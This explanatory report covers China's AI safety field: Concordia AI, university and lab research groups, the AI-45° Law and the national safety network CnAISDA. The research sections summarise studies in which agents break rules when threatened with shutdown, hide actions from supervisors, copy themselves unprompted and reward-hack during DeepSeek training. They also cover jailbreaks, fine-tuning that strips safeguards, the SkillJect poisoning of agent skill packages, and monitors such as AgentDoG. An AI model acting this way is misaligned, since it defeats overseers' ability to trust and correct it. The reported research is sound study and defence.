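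Concordia gave foreign readers several reasons not to conclude from those provisions alone that China was about to regulate loss of control. It said that most of the draft was about promoting innovation, and that the required risk assessments probably concerned matters such as privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity. In a footnote, it added that the academy was not generally considered a key influence on AI policy. Readers could check the summary against the translation.

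Concordia's Spring 2024 report highlighted the model law's proposal to give companies tax credits for safety work. By January 2025, Concordia was warning that both the timing and the likelihood of an official draft were uncertain, since an official at the legislature had suggested that lawmaking on AI would proceed in small steps. In October 2026 its newsletter was still covering drafts by experts. Foreigners who had followed this coverage from the start would have learned about striking clauses in scholars' drafts and, probably more usefully, that such clauses may never become law.

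The Cognitive Revolution interview shows the effect one well-placed interpreter can have. Nathan Labenz had not yet been to China when he recorded it. After talking to Tse, he told his listeners that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who cites China's behaviour to justify their own recklessness. He carefully presented the picture as Tse's account and admitted that he lacked expertise. He visited China the following summer and could form his own impressions, which most of his listeners can't do.

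### Foreign ideas in Chinese laboratories

Ideas also travel into China through Concordia, though it is harder to show that they arrived because of it. One example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. American and British companies published the first ones. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined 15 others from around the world in promising to work on such frameworks. According to Concordia, Tse used the same summit to call for international agreement on red lines, along with testing and countermeasures for the largest risks.

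The next year, Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab published a Chinese framework that included these ideas. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that serve as earlier warnings. Concordia describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI.

Concordia deserves only part of the credit. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on a list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and scientists at a meeting in the same series, in Venice that September, called for safety frameworks. Chinese researchers could have picked up both ideas there. Concordia probably helped turn an idea senior scientists had endorsed into a text a laboratory could use.

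At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group, in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring whether countries could recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Both aims fit what Concordia and many others have argued for, so they are weak evidence that Concordia has influenced officials.

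### What the social-enterprise form gains and costs

Labenz suggested to Tse that the Western organisation most like Concordia was FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does safety research and brings experts together. Tse agreed that the two had a lot in common, but said that Concordia was also heavily involved in national policy and standards. Access to that work is probably the main benefit of being a Chinese organisation with a business-like form. A foreign non-profit could hardly take a senior role on a committee of a Chinese industry alliance, and a university group would have to fit such work around teaching and publication.

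If Concordia is a company, it also had the advantage of being able to move quickly, because it needed no sponsor. It published its first large report just before the Bletchley summit, when foreign officials most wanted one, and a much revised edition seven months later. Consulting fees also make up for some of the donations it doesn't receive.

The fees create a conflict of interest, because Concordia writes about the safety practices of Chinese AI companies and may be advising some of them. Concordia acknowledges the conflict in its 2024 statement. It says that it believes its findings are objective, that it discloses the fees so readers can judge, and that none of its business with the companies was connected with the report.

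That answer is more candid than many consultancies would give, but it doesn't go far enough. A reader who doesn't know which companies pay Concordia can't check whether it treats them more gently than others. Bias could also affect which questions Concordia asks, even if no client paid for a particular report. The biosecurity job advertisement lists consulting among the researcher's duties, which suggests that Concordia doesn't strictly separate research from consulting. Publishing a list of clients would help a good deal. In its favour, Concordia has published test results that reflect badly on developers, such as the May 2026 finding on loss of control.

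Dependence on officials is harder to measure. Tse observed that technology and policy circles are "quite intertwined" in China's AI cities, much more so than in Silicon Valley and Washington. An organisation that lost the goodwill of officials could therefore also lose its access to companies and laboratories. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that the Communist Party's aims for AI, which centre on its political goals, seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. Concordia says it takes no government money, but that doesn't rule out dependence, since officials can withhold invitations from an organisation they have never funded.

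Concordia AI's English-language writing contains some mild criticism of the Chinese state. The first newsletter said it "remains to be seen" whether the Chinese government, or any other, would act meaningfully on extreme risks. The review of 2024 noted that there had been no news of a safety laboratory in Shanghai since the city's government set it up that July, and that China had released few details about its plans for a new group at the United Nations. Tse was much blunter about the United States in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a Time article that attacked a "reckless race to the bottom" in Washington. He was trying to persuade Americans, so it is natural that he criticised American policy, but an organisation in Beijing would also take a much greater risk by writing about the Chinese government in the same tone.

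### Other small groups

Few other organisations in China resemble Concordia. RealAI, which grew out of Tsinghua, comes fairly close on the technical side. Its researchers worked with a Tsinghua group to test whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, two chatbots that could interpret pictures. But RealAI is a commercial AI security firm and does not have Concordia's role in policy or international dialogue.

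Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI has interests closer to Concordia's. Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and he proposed a council working group on the dangers. His standing doesn't depend on the centre, because he is a senior researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and in 2023 was one of seven members of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Tse has no comparable state post, so Concordia is more independent than Zeng but has to earn its invitations through useful work.

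The training community run by CMLKevin and Sun is also small and independent. Even counting the translation groups Thoughts Memo and Babel Translation, there are about half a dozen small groups, and their work differs widely. By comparison, Tse said in 2025 that Concordia had counted around 31 Chinese research groups with several safety papers each.

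## Who does the technical research, and what has it found?

Universities do most of China's technical research on frontier AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab is involved in about a tenth of it, and AI companies do some, often in joint papers with professors. The field has grown quickly since 2023, and much of the recent work is on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### Counting the papers

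Concordia AI tracks the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. In its Spring 2024 report, it reported an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. The monthly figure reached around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes, citing Concordia's July 2026 report. By then Concordia had identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

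The growth is real, but its exact pace is uncertain because the 2024 figure is a half-year average, while the later two are for single months that could have been unusually busy or quiet. Concordia's database held more than 700 papers published between April 2023 and November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). That averages about 22 a month, which is consistent with the growth.

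The database includes only papers and preprints that have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and study frontier models, which for Concordia means mainly large models and AI models for scientific research. Concordia identifies key groups by the last two or three names on each paper, which in computer science usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three frontier safety papers from the past year.

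This rule favours steady output, because a group can get onto the list with three routine papers but not with a single brilliant one. The number of groups also changes when Concordia changes the rule. It fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, even though more Chinese groups were taking an interest in the subject, because Concordia tightened its criteria and merged two Tsinghua teams into one. The difference between the 31 or so groups that Tse mentioned in 2025 and the 28 in the 2026 report is therefore weak evidence that the field shrank.

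Deciding which groups count as Chinese also takes some judgment. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Concordia left ByteDance Research off its map of the groups because staff in the United States had done the relevant work.

The biggest omission from Concordia's count is research on small models, which it excludes to keep the dataset well defined. Concordia acknowledges that this leaves out many safety papers. Interpretability is affected most, because researchers who want to see what happens inside a model often start with a small one. The count also misses companies' unpublished research and gives careless and careful papers equal weight.

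Concordia tried to assess quality in 2024. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who appeared in a Stanford list of the top 2% of scientists in each field. Those honours could be for any kind of research, so they suggest that able people had moved into the field but don't show that the safety papers were good. Concordia also works with some of the groups it counts. Tse and his colleague Duan Yawen contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The database is public, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check the entries.

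The only available figure for comparing China's output with that of other countries is a guess by Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce somewhere between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. China would be level with them at the bottom of that range and several times behind at the top. A fair comparison would apply Concordia's filter to American papers and decide how to count joint papers, and Labenz's estimate does neither. Even a fair comparison of papers would miss a lot of American work, because safety researchers there publish much of it as blog posts and company reports.

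### The main groups

Shanghai AI Lab covers the widest range of topics. In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* described the lab's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs, with safety not a stated focus. But its staff had already built several safety benchmarks and ran OpenCompass, a widely used model evaluation platform that includes tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack. They have since published on cyberattacks, agents, interpretability and AI in science. Because the lab's director chairs TC260's AI safety group, its methods have a more direct route into official tests than a professor's would.

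Yang Yaodong works on alignment at Peking University, which is public, like the other universities here. His work in 2024 included weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model corrects the output of a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may soon face, that of supervising systems more capable than themselves. A separate laboratory at Peking used a model's internal activity to identify the beliefs it attributed to different characters in a story.

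Several teams at Tsinghua do technical safety research. Huang Minlie leads work on conversational AI and foundation models, and another group specialises in natural language processing. A third, TSAIL, studies attacks on AI systems. In one project it used a team of chatbots playing different roles to break into systems of several cooperating agents. Tsinghua researchers often publish with companies, including Tencent, Ant Group and the start-up 01.AI.

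The natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has studied the safety of models that use outside tools, ways to make a model forget harmful material, and watermarks that identify AI-written text. Yang Min, who heads computer science at Fudan, leads a separate team that builds tests for AI agents.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state research body, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) have a bigger role in governance than in this kind of laboratory work. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy co-led a November 2025 report on global AI safety with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, for a conference that the CAC organises. Academy researchers also helped Shanghai AI Lab write a cyberattack benchmark. BAAI was an early home for AI ethics in China, but Concordia did not name it on any of the technical papers highlighted in three newsletters between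 late 2025 and spring 2026, though such a short selection can miss relevant work.

Zhejiang University, which gets far less attention abroad, contributed to six of those papers, more than Tsinghua or Fudan. Others came from universities in Tianjin and Guangzhou, and one came from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. That paper is about defending models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method would be just as useful to a civilian developer, but foreign researchers would probably face trouble at home if they worked with the people who wrote the paper.

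### The AI-45° Law

Shanghai AI Lab also produced the field's best-known slogan, the AI-45° Law, which proposes that AI capability and safety should rise at the same rate. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, introduced it in a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference, and he has complained publicly that safety lags. The lab used the term in the title of a July 2025 paper on SafeWork-R1, a model meant to develop intelligence and safety together.

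The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, each scored from 0 to 100. The points where the two scores are equal form a 45-degree line. A model below the line scores higher on capability than on safety.

Suppose a hypothetical Model A scores 40 for capability and 45 for safety, which puts it 5 points above the line, while Model B scores 80 and 60, which puts it 20 points below. Model B does worse by Zhou's rule despite its higher safety score. This part of the idea is sensible because a model that can do more harm needs better safeguards, so a safety score of 60 may be plenty for one model and too low for another.

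The rule can mean either that every model should be on or above the line, or that each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. Suppose Model B is the successor to Model A. Capability rose by 40 points and safety by 15, a slope of 0.375 or an angle of about 21 degrees, so the developer fails on both readings. But a developer that started 20 points below the line and then improved both scores equally would stay 20 points below it, satisfying the second reading but never the first. Labenz uses the second reading when he describes the rule as a slope of one, but the first when he judges that China is currently "below the line". He adds that people in the Chinese field don't much dispute this judgment.

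A more serious difficulty is that the angle depends on the units. Suppose the safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. If a tester switches to easier requests and Model B refuses 85% of them, it moves above the line even though the model hasn't changed. A percentage scale also gives every percentage point equal weight, although going from 50% to 51% barely changes the number of failures and going from 98% to 99% halves it. Plotting failures on a logarithmic scale would give a different slope from the same data, and neither slope is more correct than the other.

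Safety also covers several different properties. A model might reliably refuse to help with weapons but still resist being switched off, and averaging the two results would hide the second problem. In China, the average may also include conformity with national values and rules. FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark, tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness. CAICT observed in November 2025 that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks. A Chinese developer could therefore move closer to the diagonal by tightening its political filters.

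Very weak models are also hard to place. A model that knows no chemistry can't help make a chemical weapon, even if it has no safeguards. It belongs near the top if the vertical axis measures how unlikely the model is to cause harm, but at the bottom if the axis measures the strength of its safeguards.

Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform comes closest to putting the graph into practice. It plots capability scores against safety scores for 47 frontier models, separately for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Separate plots address the averaging problem but not the problem of units. They can still support a useful, more modest claim that doesn't depend on the number 45, which is that a model's safeguards have fallen behind if it beats another model on capability but does worse on the same safety test. Zhou's law also has substance as a rule about effort,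 because it implies that a developer whose safety work falls behind should hold back new capabilities until that work catches up, although it doesn't oblige any developer to do so.

### Safeguards that come off

Chinese developers release many open-weight models, so it makes sense that Chinese researchers study how people remove the safeguards. Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. If those examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it can stop refusing them.

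Safety training usually leaves a model's underlying knowledge in place. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua find this problem in unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget dangerous material. Common methods train the model to perform badly on that material. The researchers argue that this only suppresses the information, so later training can bring it back.

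Their alternative uses projection. As a model works on a question, it represents what it is processing as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A projection flattens these vectors along chosen directions, much as a shadow flattens a solid object. Many different objects cast the same shadow, so nobody can reconstruct the object from the shadow alone. Similarly, two internal states that differ only along a flattened direction become identical, so the model can no longer process them differently. Mathematically, a projection P satisfies P² = P and has no inverse unless it leaves every vector unchanged.

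The researchers tried the method on natural science questions from one standard test and on hazardous knowledge from another, WMDP, and it beat the alternatives. They say retraining cannot recover what the model has lost. The mathematics supports this for information that has passed through the projection, but somebody who already has the dangerous material might still be able to teach it to the model again by another route. School science is also a fairly weak substitute for weapons knowledge, because it lets the researchers measure forgetting but doesn't show how a determined expert would fare.

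A team at South China University of Technology took a stranger approach, which it calls self-degraded defence. It trains a model to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant, rather than to refuse them as most developers do. A question about making a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to cooperate with harmful requests, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down, leaving it of little use for anything.

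This defence worked better than others on several benchmarks. But the benchmarks use known attacks, and an attacker who had read the paper could look for a way round the defence. It also protects only models whose developers adopt it before release. A baffling answer about coffee might also annoy a customer, whereas a refusal makes clear what has happened.

Between August 2025 and March 2026, teams at Beijing-AISI (covered in the next section), Zhejiang University and Peking University also published methods for protecting, repairing or reactivating the safety of models after fine-tuning. In one paper, Zhejiang researchers propose making the repair with a single training example. If this works widely, it would help a company that has accidentally damaged its model's safeguards, but an attacker would not apply the repair.

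### Safer biological models

Protein language models are trained on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots are trained on text. Biologists use them to design enzymes and drugs. The same models could in principle produce toxins or parts of viruses.

SafeProtein, by researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton, tested how well existing safeguards work. The team assembled 429 toxin and viral proteins whose effects had been confirmed in laboratory experiments, then tried to get protein models, including ESM3 and DPLM2, to regenerate them. The attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time.

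That number is the highest success rate, not the average, and success meant that the model reproduced the sequence or structure of a harmful protein already known to science. Someone who wanted to use the protein would still have to make it in a laboratory, and a model that can reproduce a known toxin can't necessarily invent a new one. The finding does show that the filters in widely used models were poor in 2025, and developers can use the benchmark to check whether theirs have improved.

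As a remedy, Zhejiang University researchers built a database that links harmful proteins to safe ones through shared biological properties, then trained models to prefer the safe ones. The links matter because a crude filter could damage a model's knowledge of a whole family of proteins to block a few. The researchers tested the method on ProtGPT2, Progen2 and InstructProtein, and reported better safety with no loss of useful function. A natural next step would be to run the SafeProtein attacks against models trained this way, since developers of a defence tend to test it less harshly than outsiders do.

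### Measuring cyberattack skills

Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to test models' hacking ability under more realistic conditions. Many such tests give a model one computer with one known weakness, but real attackers rarely face such a simple target. In PACEbench, the model faces several machines, doesn't know which are vulnerable, and may have to combine several weaknesses to make progress. Some machines also run real defensive software.

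The team tested seven frontier models in 2025. The models completed some of the simple tasks that involved a single weakness, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past the defences. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

PACEbench's conclusion probably no longer holds. It describes models from 2025, and in August 2026 Concordia AI's risk indices showed a severalfold rise. In October 2026 Concordia AI was reporting on curbs to the cyber-offence abilities of Kimi, a leading Chinese model, and such curbs would make little sense if these models were still harmless. The benchmark itself is still useful. Every model scored zero on its hardest level, which leaves room to measure progress, so running it again on current models would be more informative than most new benchmarks.

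### Agents that put the task first

AI agents can do damage that chatbots can't, because they can take actions. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile tested ten frontier models as agents on tasks that could be finished only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

The agents broke rules especially when they appeared to be threatened with shutdown, or when they served a specific person or company, whose interests they would favour at other people's expense. Models with stronger reasoning did no better overall, but they broke rules more openly and produced justifications for doing so. In this and other Chinese studies, some agents also hid what they had done from the people supervising them.

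The researchers built each scenario so that the honest course meant failing the task. Most office work isn't like that, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that agents misbehave in two-thirds of ordinary jobs. It shows what these models tend to do when honesty conflicts with finishing the task. How often that conflict arises will depend on what people ask agents to do and how many agents they use.

Shanghai AI Lab used a similar design to study whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The researchers gave models some reason to do so, either a sudden surge in workload or a cut in computing resources. They scored four stages separately: whether the model noticed that something needed doing, formed an intention to copy itself, made a copy, and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled copying. Scoring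 the stages separately is a good idea because a model that tries to copy itself and fails calls for a different response from one that could easily do it but never tries. As in the dilemma study, though, the researchers chose the circumstances to provoke the behaviour.

Agents are also open to attack from outside. SkillJect automates the poisoning of the plug-in packages that give coding agents extra skills. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a crude version. The paper argues that existing filters catch obviously malicious instructions but miss ones that look like a normal step in the work, and it recommends checking whether a package's code matches its documentation.

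Two Chinese teams have built defences. Shanghai AI Lab built AgentDoG, which monitors an AI agent and identifies where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The lab found that AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger general-purpose models. The lab offers the monitoring models for free, along with a test set of 500 agent interactions checked by people. It designed both the monitor and the test, which is common in the field but tends to inflate the monitor's scores.

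AIR, from Tianjin University, is designed to handle failures that safeguards don't prevent. It detects an incident while the agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each of detection, repair and removing the cause. Those are good results, but if each stage succeeded exactly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed in only about 73% of incidents.

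Testing agents takes a lot of work because somebody has to build a convincing environment for each scenario. AutoControl Arena, from Yang Min's team at Fudan, runs files, databases and tools as real code so that they behave consistently, and uses a language model to supply the conversation and other changeable parts. This should make it much easier to vary a scenario, which would help answer the complaint that studies like these rest on a few contrived situations.

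### Reward hacking at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has published a paper, co-authored by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with evidence of misbehaviour from its own training. According to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026), the company found that agents were already learning to exploit loopholes instead of solving problems in the intended way.

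Reward hacking often starts with badly built practice tasks, which CMLKevin and Sun want to repair. They argue that agents trained on such tasks also pick up other dangerous tendencies.

The scale of the training makes it hard for people to spot agents that cheat. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, by editing files or installing programs, so each attempt needs a fresh sandbox, a disposable, isolated copy of a computer. The technology journalist 克雷西 (2026), in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*, describes DSec, the system DeepSeek built to provide these sandboxes. It can produce 3 million sandboxes a day and run 380,000 at once, on a cluster with about 30,000 processor cores. If agents cheated in one attempt in 10,000, there would be 300 cases a day at full capacity.

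DSec offers four levels of isolation. A simple programming puzzle needs only a function that runs and returns an answer. Software engineering tasks get a container, which holds a working Linux system. Security exercises and tasks that involve operating a browser run on a lightweight virtual machine, because a faulty agent might otherwise crash the computer it runs on. Agents that learn to use commercial software get a complete virtual computer with Windows or macOS. Stronger isolation limits the damage an agent can do outside its sandbox, but the company still has to repair any badly designed task inside it. DeepSeek has also taken measures against reward hacking itself, and Concordia's newsletter covered them in October 2026.

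This is valuable evidence because outside researchers almost never see a leading developer's training runs. But, as is usual when a company reports on itself, DeepSeek decides which failures to describe, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work at that scale.

### Strong and thin topics

Research is now strongest on agent security and attacks on safeguards. Both subjects suit university groups, which can download an open-weight model, attack it and publish a success rate within a few months. Public events have also encouraged this work. When OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, Tsinghua and Ant Group produced a security framework for it and Beijing-AISI released a tool for auditing it. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found a vulnerability and supplied a patch, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

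Interpretability research was scarce in the 2024 count but has since grown. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published on how jailbreaks work inside a model and on which parts of a model are responsible for safe behaviour. A March 2026 paper from Shanghai AI Lab starts from the gap between a model's well-behaved answers and how it represents moral questions internally.

Chinese research on supervising systems more capable than people remains more limited. In 2024 Concordia AI described this work as "preliminary attempts", but its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered a group of papers on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far beyond human ability. Superalignment is harder to test than a jailbreak, and it is less attractive to researchers who need to publish regularly.

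Labenz also asked whether anyone was trying to give AI a character rooted in Chinese philosophy, as opposed to a set of rules, and nobody he met was. One professor said that his own generation were all engineers and had never really studied philosophy. Labenz's conversations covered only two weeks, but the published work fits his impression, since most of it concerns whether models obey rules and how people get models to break them.

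He also thinks that many Chinese papers have close Western counterparts, and the research presented at the launch of Tsinghua's safety hub acknowledged earlier work by American and British groups. It would be unfair to call this copying. At an event alongside the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a presentation on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer could switch off. An American company and Anthropic had published a similar idea that same month, and he believes the Chinese team developed it independently. Still, if Chinese researchers mostly share an agenda with researchers abroad, they will also share their blind spots.

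### Do companies use the research?

Companies take part in technical safety research. Alibaba worked with Renmin and Zhejiang universities on interpretability, ByteDance with Shanghai AI Lab on safety in scientific subjects, and Tencent with Tsinghua on risks that appear during training. Labenz heard that one large Chinese technology company has an agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and writes a report on it.

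It is much harder to show that the results change products. A joint paper shows that a company's researchers were interested, but they may have little to do with the people who decide when to release a model. AgentDoG is free to download, but downloads would not show that a company relies on it either.

Chinese AI companies disclose too little to show how much safety testing they do. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results.

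The best account of what happens inside the companies comes from CMLKevin and Sun, who have talked to employees. They report that companies assign too few people to deal with faulty training tasks, because project leaders want their senior researchers working on capabilities and most employees consider slower development too great a drawback. CMLKevin and Sun have an interest in describing a shortage, but DeepSeek's paper makes their explanation easy to believe, because reward hacking, the safety problem on which a leading Chinese developer has published its own findings, also makes the product worse.

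## Does China have an AI safety institute?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, but in October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own. Its members test models, do research and help write standards, as they did before it existed.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Most do some mix of testing models for dangerous abilities, conducting technical research, helping to write standards, and representing their country in talks with similar bodies abroad.

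Britain's institute is the usual point of comparison. It began with a budget of £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. One of its first plans was to test whether language models make it easier for novices to launch cyberattacks. It also researches safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The American institute also tests models, and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

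Elmgren and Guest point out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that the European Union's AI Office represents the EU at AISI meetings, even though it is a regulator and does almost no research. Canada, France and India have each divided the work among existing organisations. A country can therefore have a recognised AISI without setting up a new agency or a testing team, so CnAISDA's unusual form doesn't disqualify it.

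### How CnAISDA came about

China was slow to name a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not join the countries that promised to build a network of these institutes. It was also not among the network's ten initial members that met in San Francisco that November, although some Chinese scientists took part, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

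Elmgren and Guest, writing just before the San Francisco meeting, suggested several reasons for the delay. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local institute and wanted it to become the national one. China wants to lead on AI governance, so it would look bad copying a British and American invention, and even worse if it set up an institute that the network then refused to admit.

Meanwhile, a small group of well-connected experts was pushing for a Chinese AISI. Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) conference in June 2024. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for one, and Yao told the World AI Conference (WAIC) that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues also credit Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG),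 and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that more than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online. Xue told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AISI and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other AISIs.

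It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Unlike the others, CCID had done little work on AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and another part of it offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among the many people worried about safety.

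At the launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation, including keeping dangerous models from spreading, stopping terrorists from using AI, and helping poorer countries to govern it. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes early warning but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because, without a threshold to measure models against, a warning can be a matter of judgement.

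### A network with government support

CnAISDA's leaders said from the start that it had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng did so at WAIC, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Huo heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. Singer and colleagues had guessed the month before that the commission might be the backer.

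Huo's remark doesn't establish which department CnAISDA answers to or whether it can commit the government to anything. In February 2025, DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though the state supervises all its members.

Singer and colleagues infer that the government preferred a network for two reasons. A new agency would have forced it to choose between Beijing and Shanghai, and between laboratories with competing claims to expertise. A network also brings no new rules for AI developers, whose growth the leadership wants to encourage. Their study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Officials have not given a reason, but this explanation fits the rivalry of 2024 well.

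The Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". In the official English name, safety comes first and "association" replaces "network". Singer and colleagues think the order may be deliberate, emphasising safety to foreigners and development at home, where balancing the two is a standard Party formula. "Association" may also help avoid confusion with the international network of AISIs.

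The difference in order may be less deliberate than it looks. I-AIIG, which helped organise the Paris launch, put development first in the English headline of its report and safety first in the last paragraph. Fu Ying called the body a "Network" in an English-language article that same week. In March 2026, I-AIIG (2026) again put development first in English. If the order were a careful message to foreigners, the people closest to CnAISDA would probably be more consistent.

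### What CnAISDA has done

The latest published account of CnAISDA's resources is *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers in which Singer and colleagues followed up on their study. They reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no separate budget and no Chinese-language website. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website named a group of experts but, at least at the launch, no director.

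CnAISDA's best-known activity is a three-hour plenary at WAIC in July 2025, the conference's first main session explicitly focused on AI safety. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke alongside Yao and Xue. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because CAICT advises on policy and tests models. The most concrete product was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, but this was a CAICT project to which CnAISDA lent its name.

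CnAISDA was still active in 2026. In March, its experts met the Safe AI Forum, a foreign group that works on international AI safety, at Tsinghua. On 18 July, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

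That meeting was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models and divided the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab described a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's AI safety practices. This may have practical consequences, because in April the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had put assessment of AI security maturity on its 2026 priority list, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But the work presented belonged to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. I-AIIG reports no joint test or agreement from the evening, and the role of AI safety institutions was one of the topics for discussion.

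In 2025 Geopolitechs expected a new world AI organisation, which China had just proposed, to replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The organisation was founded on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but CnAISDA was still active and held its evening meeting two days later. The two bodies have different audiences, as the founding countries that China Economic Review names, such as Russia, Brazil and Ethiopia, were not among the initial members of the AISI network. The Chinese government could also compete for CnAISDA's role, because Beijing and Washington agreed in May 2026 to hold their own talks on AI, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

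### Beijing-AISI is a different body

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a municipal body, though it calls itself Beijing-AISI, which makes it sound like the national institute. Several bureaus of the Beijing city government set it up on 3 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, five months before CnAISDA appeared. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads it, and his deputy at the launch was Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI research institute. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University.

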